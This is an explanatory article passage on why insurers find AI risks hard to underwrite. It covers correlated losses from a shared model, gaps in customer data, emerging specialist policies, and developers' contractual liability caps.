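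Bertram's "black box" only partly explains why insurers are withdrawing. Insurers have always covered people whose minds they can't inspect. An actuary doesn't need to know why a 19-year-old driver misjudges a bend, because decades of claims show how often it happens and what it costs. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's think tank, tested generative AI against nine traditional criteria for an insurable risk. It found the worst problems in the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the difference between what insurers and their customers know.

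That last problem has little to do with neural networks. A 2025 survey of the Lloyd's insurance market, quoted by CSIS, found that insurers collected little data on how their customers used AI and did not always know whether customers used it. Insurers can get some of this information with a questionnaire.

The average loss is hard to estimate partly because people group very different events together. CSIS lists Air Canada's chatbot loss of 812 Canadian dollars alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement and the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used AI to fake a video of its executives. An insurer that priced chatbots, training data and fraud separately would face a much narrower range of losses for each, though it would still have few past claims to go on.

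The most serious difficulty for insurers is the size of the largest possible loss. Suppose that an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million because of AI. It should expect to pay an average of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than 1 year in 500. But suppose that all the customers use the same model, which fails for everyone in one year out of 100. The average is still $10 million, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a thousand losses at once. Understanding how the model works would not solve this, because a simple scorecard with a bad rule would also fail for every customer at once.

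Some insurers have found AI risks they can price. According to CSIS, Munich Re covers the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated itself, and Beazley makes cover conditional on a customer's answers about how it manages its AI. In September, Beazley confirmed that its policies for cyberattacks and technology errors include AI (Insurance Journal, *Markets/Coverages*, 2026). In *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026), the head of the insurer Chubb predicts a mixture of exclusions and separate AI policies, with prices that vary by customer and perhaps certificates of good practice. CSIS wants a national database of AI incidents, as well as licensed organisations to verify companies' controls. These would supply some of the missing evidence.

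The specialist policies are still small. CSIS puts their upper limit at $25 million to $50 million per customer, and reports that even OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover. Developers also use contracts to shift risk to customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the previous 12 months' fees, although OpenAI and several other developers do protect customers against intellectual property claims. An employer that pays a vendor $10,000 a year on similar terms and loses a $2 million discrimination case over the vendor's hiring tool could recover at most $10,000 under the contract. If the employer's own insurance excludes AI, it would have to pay the other $1.99 million itself.
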